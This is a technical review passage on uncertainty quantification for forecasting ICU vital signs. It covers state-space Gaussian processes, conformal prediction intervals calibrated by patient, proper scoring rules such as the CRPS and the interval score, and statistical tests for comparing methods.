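The calculation, known as a Kalman filter, goes through the readings in order. For each one, it carries the estimate forward to the time of that reading, which widens the uncertainty, and then corrects the estimate with the reading, which narrows the uncertainty.

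For the patient whose heart rate was 4 beats above the mean at hour 1 and 8 above at hour 2, with the same hyperparameters as before, the filter's estimate after the first reading is 3.8 above the mean with a slope of zero. Its forecast for hour 2 is 1.9 above the mean. The reading of 8 raises the estimate to 7.7, with a slope of −0.2 beats per hour. The forecast for a new reading at hour 3 is then 3.7 above the mean with a standard deviation of 9.0, exactly what the matrix formula gives. The filter also computes the log marginal likelihood as it runs, by adding up the log probability of each reading under the forecast made just before it.

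The state-space method takes perhaps 50 operations per reading, so 48 hours of minute-by-minute heart rates (2,880 readings) take about 150,000, compared with 8 × 10⁹ for factorising the matrix. The answer is exact if the kernel has an exact state-space form of finite size. The squared exponential kernel doesn't, so it has to be approximated. The state-space method also requires inputs that fall in a single order, which rules out windows with 25 coordinates. The linear-time method of Wenger and colleagues works for any kind of input, but it approximates the GP.

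### Training time and delay at the bedside

A hospital can train a model overnight, but a forecast has to arrive before it goes out of date. A method can be fast to train and slow to predict, or the reverse. Ober and colleagues left prediction time out of their total runtimes and suggest that future benchmarks measure it.

For models of the size discussed here, the delay in computing a forecast is rarely a problem. An exact GP trained on the MIMIC windows needs about 1.5 × 10⁹ operations for the variance of one forecast. At 10¹⁰ operations per second, a modest speed for an ordinary computer, that takes 0.15 seconds, and the monitor sends a new reading only once a minute. SGPR with 1,000 inducing points needs about a million operations, and 10 draws from the BNN need about 150,000. The exact GP's main drawback at the bedside is that its 12 GB matrix has to stay in memory.

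Wang and colleagues argue that the repeated passes of Monte Carlo dropout limit its use in real time. That can be true of a large network, but ten passes through a small one take well under a millisecond at the same computing speed, so RUE's single extra pass through a decoder is not much of an advantage on these datasets.

Methods that adapt to each patient do part of their training at the bedside. Cheng and colleagues updated their GP's kernel after every new reading, so each update has to finish before the next reading arrives. A GP with fixed hyperparameters in state-space form needs only one correction per new reading, however long the record is.

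Published forecast delays are comparable only if researchers measure them in the same way. They should time one patient at a time, because processing 1,000 windows together on a GPU makes the average delay look shorter. They should include scaling and gap-filling in the measurement, run it on the kind of computer the ward would use, and report the slowest 1% of forecasts as well as the average.

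## Turning each method's output into comparable prediction intervals

Sparse GPs, BNNs and the newer methods return a mix of distributions, intervals and scores. To compare them, researchers must first convert every output into an interval for the same vital sign at the same nominal coverage level. *Conformal prediction* does this by setting interval widths from a model's errors on held-out calibration patients, without assuming that the errors are normally distributed.

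### Split conformal prediction

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, describe the usual version, split conformal prediction:

1. Train the forecaster on the training patients, then leave it unchanged.
2. Forecast each of the $n$ calibration cases and record a score, usually the absolute error $|y-\hat y|$.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ and $\alpha=0.05$ for a 95% interval. Call this value $\hat q$.
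4. For a new case, report the interval $\hat y\pm\hat q$.

Suppose there are 99 calibration patients with one heart rate forecast each. Then $k$ is 95, and if the 95th smallest error is 12 beats per minute, a new forecast of 83 gets the interval 71 to 95.

The guarantee rests on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. The new patient's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the calibration errors, and in 95 of those places it is no larger than $\hat q$. In general,

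$$1-\alpha\ \le\ \Pr(y\text{ falls in the interval})\ \le\ 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. With 19 calibration cases, a 95% interval uses the largest error. With fewer than 19, the only interval that keeps the guarantee is infinitely wide.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration groups, so the coverage from any one group of 99 patients could easily be 93% or 97%. It also holds only on average over new patients, so coverage can still be poor for unstable patients.

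For quantile regression, the score is the distance by which a reading falls outside the forecast interval, and is negative when the reading falls inside. If $\hat q$ is 2, an interval of 73 to 93 becomes 71 to 95. If $\hat q$ is −1.5, the interval was too wide and shrinks to 74.5 to 91.5.

### Dividing errors by an uncertainty score

Plain split conformal prediction gives every patient the same width. *Normalised conformal prediction* divides each calibration error by the model's uncertainty score $u(x)$ for that case, and multiplies by the new patient's score at the end:

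$$s_i=\frac{|y_i-\hat y_i|}{u(x_i)},\qquad \text{interval}=\hat y\pm\hat q\,u(x)$$

The score can be a GP's standard deviation, the spread of dropout runs or a RUE total, because $\hat q$ converts it into the right units. Wang and colleagues used this method for all their baselines, and their own copula and nearest-neighbour intervals for RUE.

Multiplying every uncertainty score by the same constant changes nothing, because $\hat q$ shrinks by exactly that constant. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 4 beats for calm patients and 8 for unstable ones, and three models all know that the second group is twice as hard to forecast:

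| Model | Stated standard deviations | Coverage of its own 95% intervals | $\hat q$ | Conformal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 2 and 4 | 67% | 3.92 | ±7.8 and ±15.7 |
| Calibrated | 4 and 8 | 95% | 1.96 | ±7.8 and ±15.7 |
| Underconfident | 8 and 16 | over 99.9% | 0.98 | ±7.8 and ±15.7 |

After conformal prediction, differences between the three models' intervals depend only on forecast accuracy and the ratios between patients' scores. The overall scale of each model's scores no longer affects its intervals, but $\hat q$ preserves that information. For a model that outputs a normal distribution, conformal prediction multiplies the width of the 95% intervals by $\hat q/1.96$.

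Interval widths can differ too much between patients. The two RUE scores worked out earlier, 0.3 and 4.3, would make one patient's interval 14 times as wide as the other's. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014) reduces such ratios by dividing by $\gamma+u(x)$ instead of $u(x)$, where a larger constant $\gamma$ makes the width less sensitive to the score. With $\gamma=2$, the ratio falls from 14 to 2.7. Dewolf and colleagues warn that a badly tuned constant strongly biases the score, especially where the model's own variance is small.

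Keeping the sign of the errors gives a whole distribution instead of an interval. If the forecast for systolic pressure is 96 mmHg with an uncertainty score of 7, the chance of a pressure of 90 or less is the share of signed calibration scores at or below (90 − 96)/7, or −0.86. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, describes a formal version of this idea, conformal predictive systems, and notes that it needs a substantial calibration set.

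### The noise trap

A GP's uncertainty score can be the standard deviation of the underlying curve or of a new reading, which includes the noise variance. Raw intervals need the standard deviation of a new reading. Normalised conformal prediction gives 95% coverage on average with either score, so average coverage won't show that the wrong one was used.

If the curve has a variance of 1 for a familiar window and 4 for an unusual one, the scores are 1 and 2, and the unusual window gets an interval twice as wide. Adding a noise variance of 100 to each raises the scores to 10.05 and 10.20, a ratio of about 1.015, so the two intervals are almost equally wide.

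The better choice depends on how the outcomes actually scatter. The table assumes that both kinds of window are equally common.

| True standard deviation of outcomes (familiar, unusual) | Score | Intervals | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.05 and 10.20, as the GP assumes | Curve only | ±17 and ±33 | 90% and 99.9% |
| | With noise | ±20 and ±20 | 95% and 95% |
| 10 and 20 | Curve only | ±20 and ±39 | 95% and 95% |
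| | With noise | ±33 and ±33 | 99.9% and 90% |

If the GP's noise estimate is correct, leaving the noise variance out makes the average interval 25% wider and the intervals for familiar windows too narrow. If unusual windows come from unstable patients, whose outcomes scatter more than the GP predicts, using the curve's variance alone can work better. A researcher can compare both options on the tuning patients.

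For a BNN with a noise output, adding the noise variance can instead make the intervals differ more between patients. For example, two patients might both have a model variance of 3.2 but have noise variances of 21.4 and 60. Their intervals would be equally wide if based on the model variance alone, but with the noise variance added, the second is 1.6 times as wide as the first.

A results table for a GP or BNN is hard to interpret if readers don't know which variance was used to compute the score. Wang and colleagues' paper does not specify this for either model.

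### Why windows from one patient break the guarantee

Two windows from the same patient resemble each other more than two windows from different patients, so pooled windows are not exchangeable with windows from a new patient. The 8,765 windows in the MIMIC validation group come from only about six recordings, so they do not guarantee the 95% to 95.01% coverage that exchangeable windows would.

Suppose half of all patients are calm, with forecast errors of standard deviation 4, and half are volatile, with errors of standard deviation 8. A researcher calibrates on thousands of windows from six patients. If three of the six are volatile, coverage for new patients averages 95%. If only one is, it falls to 88%, and if none is, to 81%. About one study in nine would include at most one volatile patient. Average coverage over many such studies is still 94%, so the main harm is that any single study's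 coverage depends heavily on which six patients it includes.

### Calibrating by patient

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, restore the guarantee by treating the patient as the unit. Each of the $K$ calibration patients gets the same total weight, split evenly over that patient's $N_k$ windows. One further share belongs to the new patient, whose errors are unknown and therefore count as infinite. The threshold $T$ replaces $\hat q$ and is the smallest value for which

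$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{number of patient }k\text{'s scores}\le T}{N_k}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

Coverage for a new patient is then at least $1-\alpha$ and, if there are no ties, at most $1-\alpha+2/(K+1)$. Patients with long records no longer dominate the threshold.

The proof also assumes that the windows within a patient are exchangeable, which is false for readings in time order. It still holds for a window picked at random from the patient's stay, so the guarantee applies to the average over a stay, not to the hours when the patient deteriorates.

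The formula requires at least 19 calibration patients for a 95% interval. With MIMIC's six, the highest level that gives a finite interval is 6/7, or 86%. A researcher could report 80% intervals on MIMIC, move recordings from training to calibration until there are 19 patients, or use the hierarchical jackknife+, also from Lee and colleagues. The jackknife+ computes each patient's errors with a model trained without that patient, so every patient serves for both training and calibration. Its guarantee is looser, at least in the ordinary version, where Papadopoulos notes that nominal 95% intervals are guaranteed to cover only 90%. PhysioNet 2012 has enough calibration patients for 95% intervals. Its 1,244 validation windows come from roughly 120 patients, which puts coverage between 95% and about 97%.

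*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case, common on a ward, where a few readings from the new patient are already available. The method uses half of these readings to shift the forecast towards the patient's average and the other half as extra calibration scores. It also assigns the new patient the record length of a randomly chosen reference patient, which makes the new patient comparable with the others. The guarantee assumes independent readings within each patient, and the paper's real-data example concerns incomes, so the method's value for vital signs is untested.

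### Bands that hold for a whole trajectory

A clinician may want a band that contains all of a patient's future values at once. Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, construct one for patients who attend at irregular times. Each calibration patient contributes a single score, the largest normalised error over that patient's visits:

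$$R=\max_{t}\ \frac{|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the model's standard deviation for visit $t$. The band for a new patient is $\hat y_t\pm\hat q\,\sigma_t$ at every time, including times when no calibration patient had a visit. Taking one score per patient solves the exchangeability problem without weights.

They tested this on the volumes of two brain structures in 2,200 people from studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease, using about 414 people for calibration and aiming to cover 90% of trajectories. The raw bands of two GP-based models covered more than 90%, and conformal prediction made them narrower. The raw bands of quantile regression, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble trained on resampled data covered less than 90%, and conformal prediction widened them until they reached the target. Some of that shortfall was inevitable because the raw bands allow for error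 at each visit separately, while the test required every visit to fall inside the band.

Coverage was uneven across groups. For hippocampal volume, it was below 90% for people with mild cognitive impairment, Asian participants and some other groups. Calibrating each group separately brought them all to 90%, with wider bands for the groups that had been below it. However, each group then needs enough calibration patients of its own. The 87 Asian participants would supply about 16, enough for a 90% band (which needs nine) but too few for a 95% band.

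For vital signs, the maximum should be taken over the three horizons of one forecast, not over a whole stay. With about 1,000 windows per patient and independent Gaussian errors, a band meant to hold for the entire stay would be twice as wide as an ordinary 95% interval. The scores for single forecasts can then go into Lee and colleagues' weighted formula.

### Calibrating on a patient's own past

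To forecast later readings for a patient already under observation, a researcher can calibrate on that patient's earlier errors. Consecutive errors are related, but Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, show why split conformal prediction often works anyway. In their simulations, the loss of coverage grew in proportion to how long errors stay related, divided by the length of the record. They prove a bound of this kind for stationary series, whose behaviour doesn't change over time. For a two-day record, the ratio is about 1% if errors in minute-by-minute readings stay related for half an hour, and about 10% if errors in hourly readings stay related for five hours.

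Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, compared seven conformal methods with ARIMA's ordinary Gaussian intervals on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, with forecasts up to 12 months ahead and a coverage target of 90%. Four conformal methods and the Gaussian intervals met the target. The other three conformal methods, which were designed for or adapted to time series, did not. Split conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each horizon gave the best balance of coverage and width, followed by the Gaussian intervals.

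Results on sales data with default settings are weak evidence of which method would work best on vital signs, but two points probably carry over. Each forecast horizon should have its own threshold because errors grow with time, and calling a method conformal does not guarantee coverage on a time series.

Adaptive conformal inference was third among the leaders. It widens its intervals after a miss and narrows them slightly after each success, and its long-run coverage converges to the target even if the data change. Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, point out that such methods react only after a sudden shift, so they cover too little at first and may then cover too much to compensate. If a patient starts to bleed, for example, the intervals could miss the fall in blood pressure and be too wide for the next few hours, yet average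 coverage could still match the target. Sun and Yu's method is designed to anticipate shifts by predicting which state the series is in and using separate thresholds for each state.

### Whether to wrap every method

Applying conformal prediction to every method makes interval widths fair to compare, because a narrower interval is better only at equal coverage. It also allows the comparison to include RUE and other scores that don't come with intervals. Without conformal calibration, results can depend more on the dataset than on the method. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) compared Bayesian, ensemble and direct interval methods and found that performance varied widely across datasets. In *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024), all methods reached the desired coverage after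 conformal calibration, and some intervals also became narrower.

The objection to wrapping is that it removes one of the main reasons to use a GP or a BNN, since both are meant to give usable probabilities without calibration patients. Readers cannot tell from a table of wrapped results whether they do. The table would hide a well-calibrated GP's advantage over dropout, as well as a failed fit, such as the joint GP whose intervals covered 84%. Wrapping also uses calibration patients who could have gone into training, which matters when there are only 57 recordings. Papadopoulos avoids this for GPs with an efficient form of full conformal prediction, which uses every case for both training and calibration, but his guarantee requires exchangeable cases and so fails for overlapping windows.

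Reporting both versions answers both concerns. The table lists what to report for each method at the 95% level.

| Method | Raw interval | Score for the wrapped interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse GP, BNN, deep ensemble | Mean ± 1.96 standard deviations, including noise | Error divided by the standard deviation, stating which variance it uses |
| Quantile regression | 2.5% to 97.5% outputs | Distance outside the interval |
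| Monte Carlo dropout without a noise output | None, because noise is missing | Error divided by the spread of the runs |
| RUE | None | Error divided by the RUE score |
| Last observed value | Range of past errors | Absolute error |

Each row should give coverage and average width for the raw and wrapped versions, together with $\hat q$. Both versions should come from the same trained model. Tassopoulou and colleagues included the calibration patients in the training data for their raw models, so their two versions differ in both training data and calibration.

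Another row can show the same forecast with split conformal intervals of constant width, which take little extra computation. If a GP's normalised intervals are no narrower than these and cover unstable patients no better, its uncertainty score has not improved the intervals.

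## Scoring the forecasts and testing whether a difference is real

A probabilistic forecast should score best when its distribution matches the actual distribution of outcomes. Some common measures lack this property, including the combined criterion that Wang and colleagues used to rank their intervals. Even a score with this property is an estimate from one set of patients and training runs, so a comparison of two methods also needs a test of whether the difference would persist with other patients and runs.

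### The measures

The root mean squared error (RMSE) uses only the point forecast. For $n$ readings $y_i$ with forecasts $\hat y_i$, it is

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}$$

The log score is $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the forecast density at the recorded value $y$. For a normal forecast with mean $\hat y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\log\sigma+z^2/2+0.92$, where $z=(y-\hat y)/\sigma$.

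The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$ with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the recorded value:

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbb 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so the last observed value can go in the same table as a GP. The normal distribution has a simple formula,

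$$\text{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right]$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017) provide formulas for many other distributions in an R package. For sampled futures $x_1,\dots,x_S$, the CRPS is the average distance from a sample to the reading, minus half the average distance between two samples. For a model that outputs percentiles, twice the average quantile loss is a good approximation.

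The interval score applies to a single interval from $l$ to $u$. For a nominal level of $1-\alpha$, it is

$$(u-l)+\frac2\alpha\,\max(l-y,0)+\frac2\alpha\,\max(y-u,0)$$

At the 95% level, each mmHg by which a reading falls outside the interval costs as much as 40 mmHg of extra width. Coverage and average width are

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb 1\{l_i\le y_i\le u_i\},\qquad W=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(u_i-l_i)$$

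Suppose the third-hour systolic pressure of patients like the one in the opening example really follows a normal distribution with mean 96 and standard deviation 7 mmHg. Three models all forecast 96 but state different standard deviations. Their long-run averages are:

| Stated standard deviation | RMSE | Coverage of 95% intervals | Width | Log score | CRPS | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
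| 3 | 7.0 | 60% | 11.8 | 4.74 | 4.38 | 74.5 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 95% | 27.4 | 3.36 | 3.95 | 32.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 100% | 78.4 | 3.98 | 5.62 | 78.4 |

The RMSE cannot separate the three models. The log score, CRPS and interval score are all lowest for the honest one.

### Why a score should be proper

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster who believes the outcome follows a certain distribution gets the best expected score by reporting that distribution. The rule is strictly proper if any other report gets a worse expected score. The log score and the CRPS are strictly proper.

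The interval score is proper for the two ends of the interval because its expected value is best when both ends are at the correct quantiles. Raising the upper end of a 95% interval by 1 mmHg adds 1 to the score of every forecast and subtracts 40 from the score of each forecast whose reading lies well above it. The two effects balance when one reading in 40 lies above the upper end, which is the 2.5% that a 95% interval should leave there. The score does not measure the shape of the distribution between the ends, so judging the forecast chance of a pressure of 90 mmHg or less requires the CRPS or the log score.

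Coverage and width are not proper scoring rules. A model that reports an interval of 0 to 300 mmHg for 95% of patients and a single number for the rest achieves the nominal 95% coverage but is useless. Judged by width alone, the best interval has zero width. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) makes the same point about intervals that are much too wide or too narrow. Both measures are still worth reporting because they explain a poor interval score, but neither is a sound basis for ranking models.

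The strictly proper scores differ in how heavily they penalize a single bad miss. If the recorded pressure is 80, the model with a standard deviation of 3 gets a log score of 16.2, compared with 5.5 for the calibrated model. Their CRPS values are closer, at 14.3 and 12.1. A few confident misses can therefore dominate an average log score. The heavy penalty suits clinical warnings, but it makes the average unstable on small test sets, so the CRPS is the better primary score and the log score a useful second one.

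### The combined criterion CWFDC

Wang and colleagues judged overall interval quality by the coverage width failure distance criterion (CWFDC), where lower is better:

$$\text{CWFDC}=\frac WR+\frac DR+1000\,(0.951-C)^2$$

$R$ is the range of the signal, and $D$ is the average distance by which missed readings fall outside their intervals. The target is 0.951 instead of 0.95 because the formula adds a small safety margin. The coverage term takes these values:

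| Coverage | 100% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 92% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 2.40 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 2.60 |

The normalised width rarely exceeds 1, because an interval that wide would span every value in the data. Useful intervals are much narrower. If heart rate ranges over 140 beats per minute, an interval of ±10 beats has a normalised width of 0.14. Narrowing the intervals therefore cannot make up for the 2.6 points that a method loses at 90% coverage.

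The CWFDC can rank methods in an order that clinicians would reject. Suppose method A's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5.5 beats, and its intervals of ±10 cover 93% of readings. Method B's errors have a standard deviation of 10.2 beats, and its intervals of ±20 cover 95%. Lower is better for both the CWFDC and the interval score. The CWFDC is 0.56 for A and 0.31 for B, so it ranks B first even though B's errors are nearly twice as large and its intervals are twice as wide. The interval score ranks A first, with 26.0 for A and 47.7 for B.

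Conformal prediction targets 95% coverage for every method, so the remaining differences in coverage come largely from which patients happened to be in the calibration and test groups. If a method's true coverage is 95.1% but its measured coverage varies by two percentage points between test groups, the coverage term adds 0.4 on average, almost three times the normalised width of the ±10 interval.

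The miss distance is also flawed because it averages over missed readings only. If one reading falls 20 beats outside its interval, $D$ is 20. Narrowing three other intervals until their readings miss by one beat each lowers $D$ to 5.75, even though the intervals are worse. The interval score avoids this by averaging over all readings.

A related criterion, the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), has a different defect. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025) defines it as the normalised width, multiplied by $1+e^{-\eta(C-0.95)}$ when the coverage $C$ is below a 95% target. The constant $\eta$ is often 50. The score roughly doubles when coverage drops just below the target, yet it is zero, the best possible value, for intervals of zero width. *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019)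 gives an example of two sets of intervals with similar coverage, where the CWC is 1.21 for the much narrower set and 0.30 for the other, so the wider set is wrongly ranked as better.

*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) favours the interval score, which it calls the Winkler score, over the CWC for combining interval width and misses. For vital signs, the simplest fix is to rank the conformal intervals by interval score in the signal's own units. To average over several signals, a researcher can divide each signal's score by the score of the last-observed-value baseline. That divisor, unlike the range $R$, does not depend on the two most extreme readings.

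### Calibration at each horizon

A test that pools all horizons can miss serious errors. Suppose 4% of blood pressure readings fall below the forecast's 10th percentile one hour ahead, 10% two hours ahead and 16% three hours ahead. With equal numbers of readings at each horizon, the pooled share is 10% and the pooled error is zero, but the absolute error averages four percentage points across the horizons. A clinician using the three-hour forecast would see low pressures more often than the model predicted.

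*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that this can only go one way. Let $p_h(\tau)$ be the share of readings at horizon $h$ that fall at or below the forecast's $\tau$-quantile. With $H$ horizons, the pooled and horizon-wise errors at that level are

$$\Big|\frac1H\sum_h p_h(\tau)-\tau\Big|\ \le\ \frac1H\sum_h\big|p_h(\tau)-\tau\big|$$

The left side can never be larger, because it lets positive and negative errors cancel before taking the absolute value. A stricter test also groups forecasts by the predicted quantile. For example, about 10% of readings should be at or below the predicted 10th percentile, both when that prediction is near 80 mmHg and when it is near 120 mmHg. This quantile-conditioned error is never smaller than the horizon-wise error, because errors in different groups can no longer cancel.

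The difference was large in some of the 770 model–dataset pairs the paper tested. For one model's hourly traffic forecasts, the pooled error was a nearly perfect 0.008, but at some horizons the share of readings below a quantile was wrong by up to 38 percentage points. The errors followed the time of day and cancelled out when pooled over the 48-hour forecast.

The paper used isotonic recalibration, which relabels each forecast percentile with the share of outcomes that fell below it on earlier forecast windows. This reduced the horizon-wise error on the later windows for 62% of model–dataset pairs. Averaged over models and datasets, the horizon-wise error fell by 19% and the quantile-conditioned error by 15%, each about half the reduction in the pooled error. In one of the best cases, coverage of a model's 90% intervals for daily traffic data rose from 77% to 91%.

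The repair is limited because a single relabelling moves every horizon in the same direction. In the blood pressure example, using a lower percentile would fix the third hour but make the first hour worse. The paper shows that the horizon-wise error cannot fall below half the original gap between the horizon-wise and pooled errors, here two percentage points. A vital-sign forecaster with only three horizons can avoid the problem by fitting a separate correction for each.

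These checks can make a good forecast look wrong when a signal has a ceiling. If a patient's oxygen saturation is reliably 100%, a perfect forecast puts every percentile at 100. Every reading then counts as at or below the 10th percentile, when only 10% should, so the measured error is 90 percentage points. The paper found the same effect in solar power at night. Checking such signals separately, or scoring them by CRPS, prevents this false alarm.

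### How often a ranking reverses

Even when the score is well chosen, the ranking of methods can depend on which training data a researcher has. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, measured this for six methods: an ordinary network with a noise output, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble, SWAG, Bayes by Backprop and conformal prediction. They used one synthetic and four real regression datasets, with training sets of 30, 50, 100, 200 and, where the data allowed, 500 cases. For each size they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method on each set and scored the results on a fixed test set.

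They then fitted a statistical model to the 50 scores per method, with a separate average and spread for each method. The model also includes a shared effect for each training set, because an unlucky draw of training data worsens every method's scores. It estimates the probability that one method's true average CRPS is lower than another's. The table gives the probability that Monte Carlo dropout has a lower true average CRPS than the ensemble.

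| Dataset | 30 cases | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy (heating of buildings) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete (strength) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht (drag) | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the synthetic data, the ensemble was almost certainly better with 30 training cases and almost certainly worse with 50. On Energy, it went from worse to better between 100 and 200 cases. On Concrete, the comparison was inconclusive with 200 cases. A study that used only one of these datasets at one size could have confidently reached either conclusion.

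Bayes by Backprop, the usual way to train a BNN baseline, did well. These are the average CRPS values at the largest training size for each dataset:

| Dataset | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Bayes by Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 500 cases | 0.149 | 0.170 | 0.162 |
| Energy, 200 | 0.095 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| Concrete, 500 | 0.405 | 0.416 | 0.366 |
| Kin8nm, 500 | 0.251 | 0.537 | 0.259 |
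| Yacht, 100 | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.140 |

The variational Bayesian neural network came first on one dataset and second on the other four. Zhan and colleagues trained it for 1,000 passes through the data and dropout for 500, so the extra training may explain part of the result. They gave it the longer run because its weight distributions take longer to settle, which is reasonable, but they did not report dropout at 1,000 passes. On the synthetic data, its results hardly depended on the weight on the KL term, with three values spanning a factor of 100 giving CRPS values of 0.182 to 0.187.

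Coverage was a much less reliable guide. On the synthetic data with 50 training cases, the 90% intervals from dropout covered 69% of readings on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points between training sets. SWAG averaged 89%, but its standard deviation was 16.9 points, so coverage in a single run could be far from 90%. Bayes by Backprop covered 57% with 50 cases and 77% with 500.

Some of these figures reflect how the experiment was set up. The ordinary network's 90% intervals covered almost none of the test readings, which suggests that it had memorised its small training sets and shrunk its noise estimate to nearly zero. An ensemble of such networks has the same weakness. Early stopping might have changed the ranking. On Concrete, the conformal intervals covered 93% of test cases with 30 training cases but only 59% with 500. This should not happen if the test and training cases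 are exchangeable, so the Concrete test set probably differs from the training pool, and the rankings there may partly reflect how well each method handles that shift.

The spread between runs is also likely too small. On Concrete, two training sets of 500 drawn from a pool of 721 share about 350 cases. The test set is fixed, so it adds no variation, although in clinical data the choice of test patients may be the largest source of chance differences.

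### The minimum detectable difference

A method that is almost certainly better on average can still score worse in a new experiment. With 50 training cases on the synthetic data, dropout's average CRPS was 0.015 lower than the ensemble's, and 50 repetitions made that ordering practically certain. In a single new run of each method, dropout would have the lower CRPS only 72% of the time, because each method's score varies from run to run by about as much as the gap between the averages.

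Zhan and colleagues turn this into a minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that would show up with the right sign in 80% of new experiments:

$$\text{MDD}=0.84\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_A-\mu_B)+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the methods' average scores, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of their scores between runs. The paper's appendix gives the multiplier as 1.28, but its results match 0.84, the correct value for 80%. With 50 cases the MDD was 0.021, larger than the real gap of 0.015, which became detectable only at 200 cases. This standard is lenient, because a gap counts as detected if the better method comes out ahead by any margin.

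### Reporting one training run

Many papers train each method only once, with one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far one run can be from the average of 50 runs, using six regression datasets and training sizes from 10 to 2,000. Each run used a new training set as well as a new seed.

For the ordinary network with a noise output, the CRPS from one run differed most from the 50-run average at intermediate training-set sizes, not the smallest. On a bike-rental dataset with 100 training cases, the typical difference was 94%, and only 5.9% of runs were within a tenth of the average. On Kin8nm, the typical difference was largest at 500 cases, where it was 40%. Dropout was much steadier, with a typical difference below 10% on Kin8nm at every size. Bayes by Backprop was usually steady too,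 but on one dataset with 200 cases a few runs diverged, raising the average CRPS from about 0.5 to 2.50 with a standard deviation of 14. A published table based on one run would probably have missed the divergence, or else reported only the score of a diverged run.

Restarting the ordinary network ten times and keeping the best run on validation data helped only partly. Changing the training loss worked better. The new loss weakens the effect of a large noise estimate on the mean, which is the same adjustment Toure and colleagues made to their forecasting networks. It removed the peaks on all three datasets where the group tried it. This adjustment is therefore worth trying on a BNN or ensemble baseline with a noise output before training with more seeds.

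Neither paper uses clinical time series, and none of their datasets groups cases by patient. In the second paper, almost all the run-to-run variation had disappeared by 2,000 training cases, which suggests it should be minor on PhysioNet 2012, with 11,608 training cases. MIMIC has 38,769, but they come from about 40 recordings, so the effective number lies somewhere between 40 and 38,769. If it is closer to 40, the ranking of methods on MIMIC could be as unstable as the rankings in the tables above.

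### Testing a difference between methods

The usual test treats every window as independent, which makes chance differences look real. If each patient contributes $m$ windows and the scores of any two of them have correlation $r$, the variance of the average score is $1+(m-1)r$ times what the test assumes. The MIMIC test data have about 1,094 windows per recording, so if $r$ is 0.2, the factor is about 220. The 12,032 windows then carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the test's standard error is about 15 times too small.

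The following procedure avoids this problem:

1. Train each neural method with at least five seeds. A sparse GP with greedily chosen inducing points gives the same answer every time, so refit it on resampled groups of training patients instead, and do the same for the neural methods if there is time.
2. For each test patient, average the CRPS or interval score over all their windows and over the seeds. This gives one number per patient and method.
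3. Subtract one method's number from the other's for each patient.
4. Resample the test patients with replacement 2,000 times, keeping all of a patient's windows and horizons together, and pick the seeds at random each time. The middle 95% of the average differences is the interval to report.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each horizon and for each patient group chosen in advance.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* also resamples whole series when it tests whether calibration varies by horizon, because this preserves any dependence within a series. It recommends comparing models by paired differences, since they all forecast the same data.

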